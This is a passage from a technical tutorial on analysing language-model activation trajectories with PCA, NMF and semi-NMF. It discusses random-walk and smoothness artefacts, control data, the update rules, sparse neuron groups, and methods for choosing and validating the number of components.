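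Describing language-model reasoning takes many more dimensions. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer residual stream of eight models at the end of each sentence as the models reasoned through questions. This gave about 9,800 trajectories, with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in total. Forty principal components accounted for about half the variance.

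The 40 components hold half the variance. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a 7-billion-parameter model, they would hold only about 1 per cent, so the spread is far from even. The other half of the variance lies outside the 40 components, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not claim that reasoning stays within them. They chose that number partly to keep their later modelling feasible.

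The result is also weaker evidence about reasoning than it first appears. The 40,000 steps come from 9,800 trajectories, or about four steps each, so much of the variance could come from differences between questions rather than movement during an answer. Subtracting each trajectory's mean before fitting the PCA would separate the two. Carson and Reisizadeh also excluded steps in which the movement was below a size threshold. The eight models have residual streams of different widths, so one PCA cannot cover them all without some conversion. A single figure of 50 per cent may also hide large differences between models. The choice of layer probably matters too, because *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that later layers need fewer components than early ones to explain the same variance.

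Carson and Reisizadeh then used the order of the states, which PCA ignores. A single linear rule that predicts the next sentence's state from the current one explained about 51 per cent of the variance. The rule's errors fell into clusters, so they fitted a model that switches between four regimes, each with its own linear rule. It explained about 68 per cent of the variance on held-out trajectories. They interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. The better prediction supports the switching, but this interpretation needs separate evidence.

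### Waves from random walks

PCA can produce smooth, meaningful-looking curves from pure noise. In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a single walk that has many more dimensions than steps.

Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. The dot product of two states in the walk therefore depends almost entirely on how many steps they have in common, which is the smaller of their two positions in time. This makes YYᵀ nearly the same matrix for every such walk, and so the coefficients follow nearly the same curves whatever the random steps were. Over n steps, the coefficient of component k is proportional to

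cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²k²).

The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to 1, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The first component explains 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed both formulas on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Someone who saw two components explain 76 per cent of the variance might well conclude that the process was simple, even though every step was random.

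The first coefficient moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second moves to the opposite extreme and returns. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. In the three-token example, the coefficient's steady fall from 1.41 to −1.41 resembles the first coefficient's path, but three moments are far too few to distinguish a real trend from a random walk.

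How closely a recorded trajectory resembles a random walk depends on whether it runs over layers or tokens. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a trajectory over layers is a running sum, like a random walk. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post on this artefact, describes plots of activations over layers that people interpret as showing two behaviours, one developing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers. A random walk produces the same pattern. A trajectory over tokens at a fixed layer is not a running sum in the same direct way, but its states can still change smoothly if neighbouring tokens have similar activations.

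The pattern changes if the walk is not entirely random. If the walk has a constant drift, the first component lies along the drift and the others behave as before. If the walk is pulled towards a central point, it looks like a free walk at first, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components only once the pull balances the random steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were studying a network's weights during training, not its activations. For the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the variances of the components were like those of a random walk with a large drift.

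### Phantom oscillations

Maxwell Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* showed that smoothness over time, or small shifts in timing between signals, can be enough to produce false waves, even when the trajectory is not a random walk. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on the paper that the components of smooth data resemble the slow waves of a Fourier analysis, and that very different datasets can share these components.

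The effect of timing is easy to derive. Suppose every unit responds to the same event with the same curve z(t), but unit i has strength aᵢ and responds earlier by a small amount τᵢ. Its activation is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the curve. Without the shifts, one component would explain everything. With them, PCA finds another component whose coefficient roughly follows the slope, rising before the peak and falling below zero after it. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) uses this argument to explain unexpected components in recordings from animals' brains. In a language model, the same could happen if some units in a circuit react to a name one token later than others. The delay would be real, but the extra component would not represent a second piece of information.

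The typical warning sign that components reflect smoothness alone is a series in which each follows a single frequency and the slowest explains the most variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) defends its results from a network trained on nuclear physics by contrasting them with this pattern. The first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. This defence is convincing because alternating at every step is the fastest possible oscillation, which smoothness alone would place among the last components.

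A wave-like plot can also contain real information. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the outputs of transformers at successive points in training, and the resulting curves have turning points like those a random walk would produce. The paper treats one trend as meaningful only because separate measurements of the models' loss on unfamiliar data also show it.

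### Control data

To test whether smoothness explains a result, a researcher can run the same PCA on artificial data that are equally smooth but lack the structure in question. Shuffling the time steps of a run doesn't work as a control, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each unit's values separately changes the result, but it destroys the smoothness as well as the structure in question, so even a random walk would easily appear structured by comparison.

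A better control is a random walk built from the trajectory's own step sizes. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, shuffles these sizes and gives each step a random direction, then counts the components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance in the real trajectory and in the random walk. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed 0.82 to 0.89 times as many components as the random walks. The random walks therefore reproduced most of the trajectories' apparent simplicity, so a low number of components is not strong evidence of order by itself. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the real trajectories needed 83 of a possible 4,096 components, more than their random walks did.

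Another method keeps the frequencies in the data. *Learning in brain-computer interface control evidenced by joint decomposition* (2019) splits each channel of a brain recording into waves, shifts the wave at each frequency by a random amount that is the same for all channels, and adds the waves back together. The control data keep each channel's smoothness and the covariance matrix, so PCA returns the same components with the same shares of variance. This control can test a claim about when a coefficient rises, such as at the second mention of a name, but not a claim about how much variance a component explains. To test the latter, one can shift each unit's waves independently, which keeps every unit smooth but breaks the coordination between units.

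Components can also be tested on separate runs, which requires no artificial data. Fitting PCA to one random walk in 10,000 dimensions gives a first component that explains, on average, about 0.01 per cent of the variance in an independent walk of the same kind. A component that explains much of the variance in new runs is therefore not just a random-walk artefact. It may still reflect something uninteresting that all the runs share, such as the position of a token in the passage.

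### High variance and effect on the output

PCA ranks components by how much they vary, whether or not the rest of the network responds to them. For an output that is a weighted sum of the units, y = x · w, the variance that a component contributes to the output is

(variance of its coefficient) × (dᵢ · w)².

In a two-unit circuit whose units vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, the first principal component is unit one alone, and it explains 99 per cent of the variance. If the output weights are 0.1 for unit one and 5 for unit two, unit one contributes 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the variance of the output, and unit two contributes 1 × 5² = 25. A rank-1 PCA would therefore leave only 1 per cent of the activation variance unexplained but lose 96 per cent of the output variance.

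A unit can even matter without varying. In the three-token example, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 2), where x₂ and x₃ are the activations of units two and three. The neuron outputs 0, 1 and 2 over the run, but outputs 0 at every token if unit two is set to zero. Unit two is therefore essential to this neuron, even though its constant activation gives it zero weight in the centred component.

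Variance and importance also differ in language models. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies COCONUT, a method in which a model carries out intermediate reasoning steps as vectors instead of words. In a plot of the first two components, the early and late steps occupy different regions, connected by the middle steps. The average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly overlap, so the two components show how far the reasoning has progressed but not whether it will succeed.

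In simpler networks, variance can be a good guide. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) fitted several planes to the trajectories of a 64-unit recurrent network running without input. It measured how steeply the network's response to a cue changed with its state's position in each plane just before the cue. The plane from the study's own method scored 0.268, higher than all 1,000 random planes, and the PCA plane scored nearly as high, at 0.254. The study suggests that the methods agree because the network learned a simple task and its activity is already low-dimensional. The position of the state predicts the response but may not cause it.

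## Decomposing trajectories with non-negative matrix factorisation

PCA allows negative entries in both components and coefficients, so one component can cancel part of another. It relies on such cancellations to reproduce the variety in the data, as Lee and Seung point out in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000). NMF rules them out. For data without negative entries, it looks for the H and D that minimise

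‖X − HD‖², with no negative entry in H or D.

Each reconstructed state is then a sum of components, with nothing subtracted. In an exact fit, a component that includes a unit must have a coefficient of zero whenever that unit is silent, because no other component can cancel its contribution.

Lee and Seung also consider a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of error. Doubling all the activations and their reconstructions doubles this divergence but quadruples the squared error, so very large activations dominate the divergence less. PCA also minimises the squared error, so using it for NMF makes the two methods easier to compare.

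### The cone around the data

The non-negative mixtures of the components form a cone with its tip at the origin. An exact fit requires a cone that contains every state and stays within the region where no unit has a negative value. With two components, the cone is a flat wedge and the components lie along its edges.

The three-token run has the states (2, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2). In each state, unit two equals the sum of the other two units, so all three states lie in the plane of vectors (a, a + b, b). Two components that rebuild the states exactly must also lie in this plane. Since a and b cannot be negative, the components' directions can only range from (1, 1, 0), where b is zero, to (0, 1, 1), where a is zero.

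The states (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) lie exactly on these edges. A narrower wedge would leave out at least one of them, and a wider one would include negative activations. The components must therefore be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with these coefficients:

| Moment | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

The solution is unique except for the order and scale of its components. Doubling a component and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged, so the researcher can compare coefficients across components only after fixing the components' lengths.

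### When several dictionaries fit

Suppose another run passes through (3, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 4, 3). These states lie in the same plane, but no unit ever falls silent, so none of them reaches the edges of the widest wedge. Several dictionaries now rebuild the run exactly, including these two:

| Moment | Wide wedge: (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Narrow wedge: (3, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
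| 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | ½ and ½ |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

Any wedge between the wide and narrow ones also works, but the choice affects the interpretation. With the wide wedge, both components are active throughout the run, whereas with the narrow one, the run starts with one component alone and ends with the other alone.

A factorisation is separable if every component has at least one pure state, a recorded state in which no other component is active. Pure states make the components easier to find, because each component is then a multiple of some recorded state. To find them, one can search for recorded states that no non-negative mixture of the other recorded states can reproduce.

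The solution is unique if the run is separable and every component also has a unit that belongs to no other component. Separability alone is not enough. The run above is separable with the narrow wedge because moments 1 and 3 are pure, but the wide wedge fits equally well.

The alternatives HR and R⁻¹D have the same product as H and D, but they must also be non-negative. If H has a pure state for every component, HR contains a positive multiple of every row of R, so R cannot have negative entries. If every component also has a unit of its own, R⁻¹D contains a positive multiple of every column of R⁻¹, so R⁻¹ cannot have negative entries either. A non-negative matrix whose inverse is also non-negative can only reorder and rescale the components. The three-token run meets both conditions because moments 1 and 3 are pure, unit one belongs only to (1, 1, 0), and unit three belongs only to (0,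 1, 1).

Researchers rarely know whether these conditions hold in real recordings. They can make pure states more likely by recording runs in which each suspected process occurs without the others. For indirect object identification, they might add prompts in which no name appears twice.

### Two parts or one contrast

Centred PCA also rebuilds the three-token run exactly, using the mean and one component. Let c be the amount of the contrast (1, 0, −1) in a state, which is 1, 0 and −1 over the run. Then

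(1, 2, 1) + c(1, 0, −1) = (1 + c)(1, 1, 0) + (1 − c)(0, 1, 1).

In the PCA description on the left side, unit two takes no part in the change. In the NMF description on the right side, it belongs to both components and stays constant only because one contribution falls exactly as fast as the other rises. We cannot tell from the recorded states which description is closer to how the circuit works.

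The additive description would be misleading if a single signal raised unit one and lowered unit three. NMF cannot represent a signal that lowers a unit, so it would return two components that look like separate processes. The coefficients add up to 2 at every moment and have a correlation of −1, so the two components may be opposite ends of one scale. The two curves are also not evidence of distinct phases, because a steady drift from one state to another produces them too.

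Cancellation can also happen later in the network. Suppose a later neuron receives the activation of unit one minus that of unit three. In the state (5, 10, 5), both components have a coefficient of 5, higher than at any moment in the run, but their effects on this neuron cancel out.

Language models have neurons with opposing effects of this kind. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, July 2026), a study of semi-NMF, includes an experiment on the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the neurons shared by the components for all seven days raised the model's scores for the day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Wednesday component raised the score for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the scores for the other days by 2.7 to 4.3. A large coefficient therefore does not show that a component raises every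 output it affects.

### The multiplicative updates

NMF has no general formula for the best H and D, so programs start from a guess and improve it. In the notation X ≈ HD, Lee and Seung's update rules are

H ← H ∘ (XDᵀ) / (HDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (HᵀX) / (HᵀHD),

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry and the division also works entry by entry. The program alternates between the rules until the error barely changes. Since X, H and D have no negative entries, the rules multiply each entry by a non-negative number and can never make it negative. If HD already equals X, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

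In the example, the state at moment 2 is (1, 2, 1). With D fixed at the two correct components and starting coefficients of (1.5, 0.5), XDᵀ is (3, 3) and HDDᵀ is (3.5, 2.5). The update changes the coefficients to about (1.29, 0.60), which are closer to the correct (1, 1), and reduces the squared error from 0.5 to about 0.25.

The rule is a form of gradient descent. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to H is HDDᵀ − XDᵀ. Giving each entry of H its own step size, the matching entry of H/(HDDᵀ) with elementwise division, turns the usual subtraction into the multiplication above. These steps are not small, so it is not obvious that they avoid overshooting.

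Lee and Seung prove that they do by using a simpler function that is never below the true error. Consider one state with current coefficients g. As a function of new coefficients, half the squared error is a quadratic whose curvature is DDᵀ. Lee and Seung replace DDᵀ with a diagonal matrix K, where

Kₐₐ = (gDDᵀ)ₐ / gₐ.

The new function equals the true one at g. To compare them elsewhere, write the change in coefficient a as gₐvₐ. The new function then exceeds the true one by half of

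½ Σₐ,ᵦ (DDᵀ)ₐᵦ gₐgᵦ(vₐ − vᵦ)²,

which cannot be negative because D and g have no negative entries. As K is diagonal, one can minimise the new function separately for each coefficient, and its minimum is exactly the multiplicative update. The true error there is at most the value of the new function, which is at most the original error. The same argument works for D. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, offers a supplementary guide to the proofs.

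The updates never increase the error, but they can stop reducing it before it reaches a minimum. Lee and Seung claim that repeated updates converge to a locally optimal solution, though this can fail when a coefficient is exactly zero, because multiplication cannot change it. If moment 2 starts from (0, 1.5), the rule for H leaves it there with an error of 1.5, even though raising the first coefficient would reduce the error. Programs therefore start from positive values. *Nonnegative Factorization* (2008) also mentions a simple modification that guarantees convergence.

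### Why the starting point matters

Finding the best H with D fixed is a convex problem, so any local minimum is a global one. The same is true of finding D with H fixed, but finding both together is not convex. In the three-token run, for example, swapping the two components, along with their coefficients, gives another perfect solution. If the problem were convex, the average of these two solutions would also be perfect. Instead, averaging them makes both components (½, 1, ½) and every coefficient 1, so the reconstruction is (1, 2, 1) at all three moments, with a squared error of 4.

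Reversing the order is harmless, but the starting values can also change what the components represent. Suppose three units fire one at a time, giving the states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the researcher asks for two components. The pair (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the pair (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both have a squared error of 1, the lowest possible with two components. The factorisation may therefore group unit two with either unit one or unit three, depending on the starting values.

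In larger problems, different starting values can also lead to different errors, so researchers often run NMF several times and keep the result with the lowest error. Ecco, a tool for examining the neurons of language models, starts its *NMF* from random values but uses the same random seed each time. Repeating an analysis therefore returns the same components, which a user could mistake for a sign that they are stable.

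### Signed activations

The workarounds that let plain NMF accept signed activations distort the activations in different ways. Suppose one signal drives two units in opposite directions, producing the states (2, −2), (1, −1) and (0, 0). A single component, (1, −1), with coefficients 2, 1 and 0 would describe these states exactly.

Clipping negative values to zero leaves (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so NMF returns the component (1, 0). This removes unit two and half the total squared activation. Ecco clips GPT-2's much smaller negative activations the same way.

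Shifting adds a constant to every entry. Adding 2 gives (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2), which no longer lie on one line through the origin, so an exact fit needs two components instead of one. A larger shift, such as 100, creates another problem because the three states then point in nearly the same direction, far from the edges of the non-negative region, and many different cones can contain them.

Splitting each unit into a positive and a negative half works well in this case. The states become (2, 0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0), and NMF finds the single component (1, 0, 0, 1), which recombines into (1, −1). Splitting works poorly when two processes push one unit in opposite directions. If one process adds (1, 1) and the other adds (1, −1), the state when both are active is (2, 0), which splits into (2, 0, 0, 0). The two split components instead add up to (2, 0, 1, 1). The difference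 is an error in the NMF fit even though the last two values cancel when recombined, so NMF may need an extra component for the combination.

One could also leave the negative values in X and still require H and D to be non-negative. *Nonnegative Factorization* proves that this problem is NP-hard at any rank, so no known method can guarantee the best fit in a reasonable time for large matrices. A program that improves its fit in small steps can get stuck even on a 2×2 matrix. For the states (2, −1) and (−1, 1), a rank-1 fit can reproduce the 2, with a squared error of 3, or the 1, with a squared error of 6. Small changes cannot lead from the worse fit to the better one, because they would first add positive values where the data are negative, which raises the error.

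### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, so it can use the component (1, −1) directly. It can also handle two processes that push a unit in opposite directions.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, present it as a relaxation of k-means clustering, which assigns each state to one of k groups and represents it by the group's average. Written as HD, k-means has a single 1 in each row of H and zeros elsewhere, while the rows of D are the averages. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative coefficients, so a state can be a mixture of several patterns. Translated into the notation X ≈ HD, the updates are

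D ← (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀX

H ← H ∘ √{([XDᵀ]⁺ + H[DDᵀ]⁻) / ([XDᵀ]⁻ + H[DDᵀ]⁺)}.

[M]⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M, and [M]⁻ keeps the absolute values of its negative entries, with all other entries set to zero. The rule for D is ordinary least squares because D has no sign constraint. In the rule for H, the terms that increase a coefficient are in the numerator and those that decrease it are in the denominator. All of these terms are non-negative, so H stays non-negative. The square root comes from the bounding function that Ding and colleagues use to prove that the error never increases. If X and D have no negative entries, the ratio under the root is the one in Lee and Seung's rule.

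Ding and colleagues start from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every coefficient. Without this addition, the zeros in H could never change.

If D can have negative entries, the cone has no outer limit. The three-token run has only one NMF solution at rank 2, but semi-NMF can also use (3, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 3), with coefficients (0.75, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75) for the three tokens. Wider cones also work, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

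The same freedom explains why semi-NMF often fits well. If the best rank-k approximations of the uncentred states all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, a wide enough cone with k components contains them, and semi-NMF can match the error of uncentred PCA. Non-negative data usually meet this condition. In Ding and colleagues' example with seven data points of mixed sign, the residual was 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition. They conclude that semi-NMF makes the result easier to interpret without making the fit worse. However, the close fit is weak evidence for the particular components, because many other dictionaries could achieve it.

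Lu (2025), in *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, claims to give a direct formula for a solution with the lowest possible error. With such a formula, the result would not depend on a starting point, but its dictionary would not necessarily be better than others with the same error.

Centring the data first is usually a bad idea. Centred states lie on both sides of the origin, so semi-NMF needs an extra component to represent them. For the centred three-token run, semi-NMF needs both (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), while PCA needs only one component.

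Ding and colleagues also propose convex-NMF, which keeps the cone from widening by making every component a weighted average of recorded states. In their example, this raised the residual to 0.30877. For the run with several NMF solutions, convex-NMF would give the narrow wedge, because those components are recorded states. This resolves the ambiguity by assuming that pure states exist.

### Finding small groups of neurons

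Shafran and colleagues adapt semi-NMF so that each component contains few neurons. In their tests, these components steered language models better than SAE features did, a comparison that a later section examines. Their paper writes the transposed factorisation A ≈ ZY, so X = Aᵀ, H = Yᵀ and D = Zᵀ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a set of texts and record one MLP block's neurons at every token. For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, written by GPT-4o-mini.
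2. Fill H with random values between 0 and 1, and D with random values from a standard normal distribution.
3. Update the components with D ← (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀX. The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable when two components have nearly identical coefficients.
4. Update H with Ding and colleagues' rule.
5. Apply a winner-take-all mask, which keeps the largest entries of each component by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It keeps 1 per cent of the entries for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and 5 per cent for GPT-2.
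6. Rescale each component's coefficients, taken over all tokens, to form a vector of length one. Scale the component by the opposite amount so that HD stays the same.
7. Repeat from step 3.

The paper has two errors that matter for reimplementing this method. The main text swaps the random distributions in step 2, which would give H negative values. The appendix describes step 6 as rescaling each token's coefficients, but rescaling the components could not compensate for that.

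The mask keeps about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a block of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 154 of the 3,072 in GPT-2 small. A small circuit would need a different percentage, since 1 per cent of 200 neurons is only two.

Masking also removes the guarantee that the error never rises. Step 3 finds the best D for the current H, apart from the slight effect of λ, and setting some of its entries to zero will usually make the fit worse. In return, the mask limits how far the cone can widen. If each component in the three-token run can use at most two units, three exact dictionaries remain out of the infinitely many:

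| Components | Coefficients at moments 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) |
| (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | (2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0) |

The top row is the NMF solution. Each of the other rows combines a constant component with one that moves activity between units one and three. We therefore cannot use sparsity to choose between two additive parts and a single contrast in this case.

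Shafran and colleagues find out what a component responds to by sorting its column of H to list the tokens where the component is strongest. For one component in Llama-3.1-8B, the top passages described police enacting curfews and schools implementing a framework. The researchers labelled this component "Implementing / establishing".

New text has no row in H, so they measure the cosine similarity between the component and each token's activations. This similarity can differ greatly from a coefficient because it is computed for one component at a time. At moment 3 of the example, the component (1, 1, 0) has a coefficient of zero, but its cosine similarity with the state (0, 2, 2) is 0.5 because both include unit two. Solving for new coefficients with D fixed would avoid this problem because it would fit all the components to the state together.

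Shafran and colleagues also factorised the dictionary. If D ≈ H₂D₂ at a lower rank, then X ≈ HH₂D₂, and HH₂ gives the coefficient of each broader component at each token. They repeated this at ranks of 400, 200, 100 and 50, then adjusted all the levels together by gradient descent. In GPT-2 small, one broader component responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend".

They benchmarked only ranks below 500, although a separate experiment on these hierarchies started from rank 500. They consider the multiplicative updates a limitation for extending the method and suggest projected gradient descent instead, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets any negative coefficients to zero. Unlike a multiplicative update, it can raise a coefficient that has reached zero.

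### Adding a model of time

Dynamic NMF adds a model of how the coefficients evolve. A simple version minimises

‖X − HD‖² + γ Σₜ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜT‖²,

where the matrix T, learned along with H and D, predicts each moment's coefficients from those before, and γ sets how much the prediction errors count. Shuffling the states now changes the result. Since the method favours coefficients that T can predict, a smooth and predictable curve is partly a product of the objective. A fairer test is whether T also predicts the coefficients in runs that the researcher left out of the fit.

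Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, apply a related idea to non-negative data. Their method compresses the data into a few time-varying coefficients while fitting equations for how those coefficients change. Their tests include recurrent networks with a known low-dimensional structure. But the coefficients appear inside an exponential, so the patterns multiply and cannot be read as parts of a sum.

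## Choosing the number of components and naming them

Adding components never worsens the best possible fit to the recorded states, so the fit alone is no guide to how many to use. A program's default, such as Ecco's ten components, is no better a guide.

### Error on runs left out of the fit

The simplest check is to fit D to some of the runs and measure the unexplained fraction on the others. The researcher keeps D fixed and finds new coefficients for each held-out state, by projection in PCA and by repeating only the H update in NMF.

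This check exposes a dictionary that has fitted the peculiarities of its training runs, but it seldom singles out one rank. For PCA it can't. If y is a held-out state minus the training mean, its squared error at rank k is

‖y‖² − (y · v₁)² − … − (y · vₖ)²,

and each extra component subtracts another square. Even a component made of noise lowers the error a little, because the coefficients come from the same state that they reconstruct. NMF has no such formula, since its components change with the rank, but its held-out error can also keep falling.

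Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, tested different numbers of components in NPEFF, a related method that factorises the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. On a task of judging film reviews, going from 32 to 2,048 components lowered the error from 0.53 to 0.32 on the fitted examples and from 0.54 to 0.36 on held-out ones. On a task with 151 possible answers, both errors started at 0.63 and fell to 0.32 on the fitted examples and 0.39 on held-out ones. The widening gap means that the later components partly fit peculiarities of the fitted examples, but the held-out error never rose. Matena and Raffel conclude that the choice depends mainly on how detailed a description one wants. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* similarly describes the number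 of features in a learned dictionary as a "knob" for resolution.

Researchers often look for the rank at which the error curve flattens. The curve also flattens for data from a random walk, so a bend is weak evidence of a true number of components.

### Keeping whole runs together

Neighbouring moments of a run are often nearly identical, so if the odd-numbered moments are used for fitting and the even-numbered ones for testing, many test states will be close copies of training states.

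A random walk of 300 steps in 10,000 dimensions, with every step of length one and at right angles to the others, shows how misleading this can be. Each even-numbered state differs from the midpoint of its two neighbours by half of one step minus half of the next, which has a squared length of ½. The variance of the states over the whole walk is about 300/6 = 50. A PCA fitted to the odd-numbered states, with the 149 components needed to rebuild them exactly, therefore explains about 99 per cent of the variance in the even-numbered states, although every step was random. The same components explain about 1.5 per cent of the variance in a new walk.

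Each run should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set. A single long run can be cut into long blocks, discarding the data near each cut. Prompts that differ only in a name are near copies, so they belong in the same set. The means and scaling factors should come from the training runs alone. It helps to keep a third group of runs for testing the component names, because runs that were used to choose the rank are no longer unseen.

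### Predicting hidden entries

A stricter test is to hide some entries of X, fit H and D to the rest, and use HD to predict the hidden values. Extra components can now make these predictions worse by fitting noise in the visible entries. The prediction error therefore tends to fall and then rise as the rank increases, and its lowest point suggests which rank to use.

Let M contain 1 for each visible entry and 0 for each hidden one. NMF's update for H becomes

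H ← H ∘ ((M ∘ X)Dᵀ) / ((M ∘ HD)Dᵀ),

and the update for D changes in the same way. For PCA, one can fill the gaps with column means, fit the components, replace the filled values with their reconstructions, and repeat until they settle.

Take the state (2, 2, 0) from the three-token run, hide the activation of unit one, and suppose that other runs have already supplied the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Coefficients from units two and three | Prediction for unit one |
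|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| One component per unit | 2 and 0, with unit one's unknown | none |

The rank-3 dictionary would have no error on held-out runs because it can rebuild any state. It fails here because it contains no information about how the units vary together.

The similarity of values close together in time also distorts this test. If the hidden entries are scattered, the same unit's value one moment earlier is usually visible, so a component fitted to a short stretch of one run can reproduce the hidden value from its neighbours. Hiding a unit for an entire run, while leaving it visible in other runs, prevents this.

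### Comparison with shuffled data

Another approach estimates how much each additional component would help if the units were not coordinated. The analyst shuffles each unit's values separately, fits the same ranks to the shuffled data, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. A component is worth keeping if adding it lowers the error more in the real data than in, say, 95 of the 100 shuffled copies.

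Shuffling single values destroys a trajectory's smoothness, and the wave-shifting method described for PCA can produce negative values. A circular shift avoids both problems by moving each unit's whole trajectory by its own random number of moments and wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps every value and breaks the smoothness only at the join.

This test has little power on short runs. In the three-token run, the values of unit three can be ordered in six ways relative to the other units. Two of these orders, including the original, need only two components for an exact fit, and the other four need three. A third of the possible shuffles therefore need no more components than the real data.

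### Agreement across random starts

NMF can return different components from different starting values, and there is little point in naming one that appears only once. To measure agreement at a given rank:

1. Fit the same data from several random starts, say 20, and drop any fit with a clearly higher error than the best.
2. Scale every component to length one.
3. For each pair of fits, calculate the cosine similarity between every component of one and every component of the other.
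4. Pair the components one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Standard programs solve this problem, known as linear assignment, exactly.
5. Report the matched scores for each component, including the lowest, alongside the scores of unmatched pairs.

Taking the most similar pair first in step 4 can miss the matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose A₁ has similarities of 0.95 with B₁ and 0.90 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.90 with B₁ and 0.40 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ first leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.35, whereas pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.80.

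For PCA, one should use absolute values because the signs of the components are arbitrary. For semi-NMF, one should keep the signs because the coefficients cannot be negative and so cannot compensate for a reversed component.

The run (3, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2), (1, 4, 3) from the discussion of NMF has several exact dictionaries. If two starts lead to the wide and narrow wedges, the cosine similarities are:

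| | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Both matched scores are 0.97. Unmatched pairs score as high as 0.69 because every component includes unit two, so a matched score of 0.7 would not indicate agreement in this circuit. Even the scores of 0.97 miss an important difference, which is that only the narrow wedge's components have coefficients that ever reach zero. Matching the coefficients misses it too, since their similarity is 0.96. Finding the difference requires checking when the coefficients reach zero.

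Matena and Raffel matched NPEFF dictionaries from five random starts in this way. On the film reviews, the mean similarity of the components fell from 0.93 with 32 components to 0.85 with 512, and that of the coefficients fell from 0.83 to 0.61. On the task with 151 answers, agreement hardly fell. They suggest that the simpler film-review task has fewer major factors, so a large dictionary must include minor, noisier ones. Naming usually starts from the examples with the highest coefficients, so the lower scores for coefficients are a reason to name components cautiously.

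PCA has no random start, but you can refit it on different random samples of runs and match the results. NMF needs this check too, because agreement across random starts only shows that the program keeps finding the same solution in the same data.

### Merged and split parts

If the rank is too low, separate parts merge into one component. The merged component's highest coefficients tend to occur at two unrelated kinds of moment, and the reconstruction errors concentrate in a few units. In the earlier example of three units that fire one at a time, the merged component (1, 1, 0) reconstructs the state (1, 0, 0) as (½, ½, 0), assigning half the activity to a silent unit.

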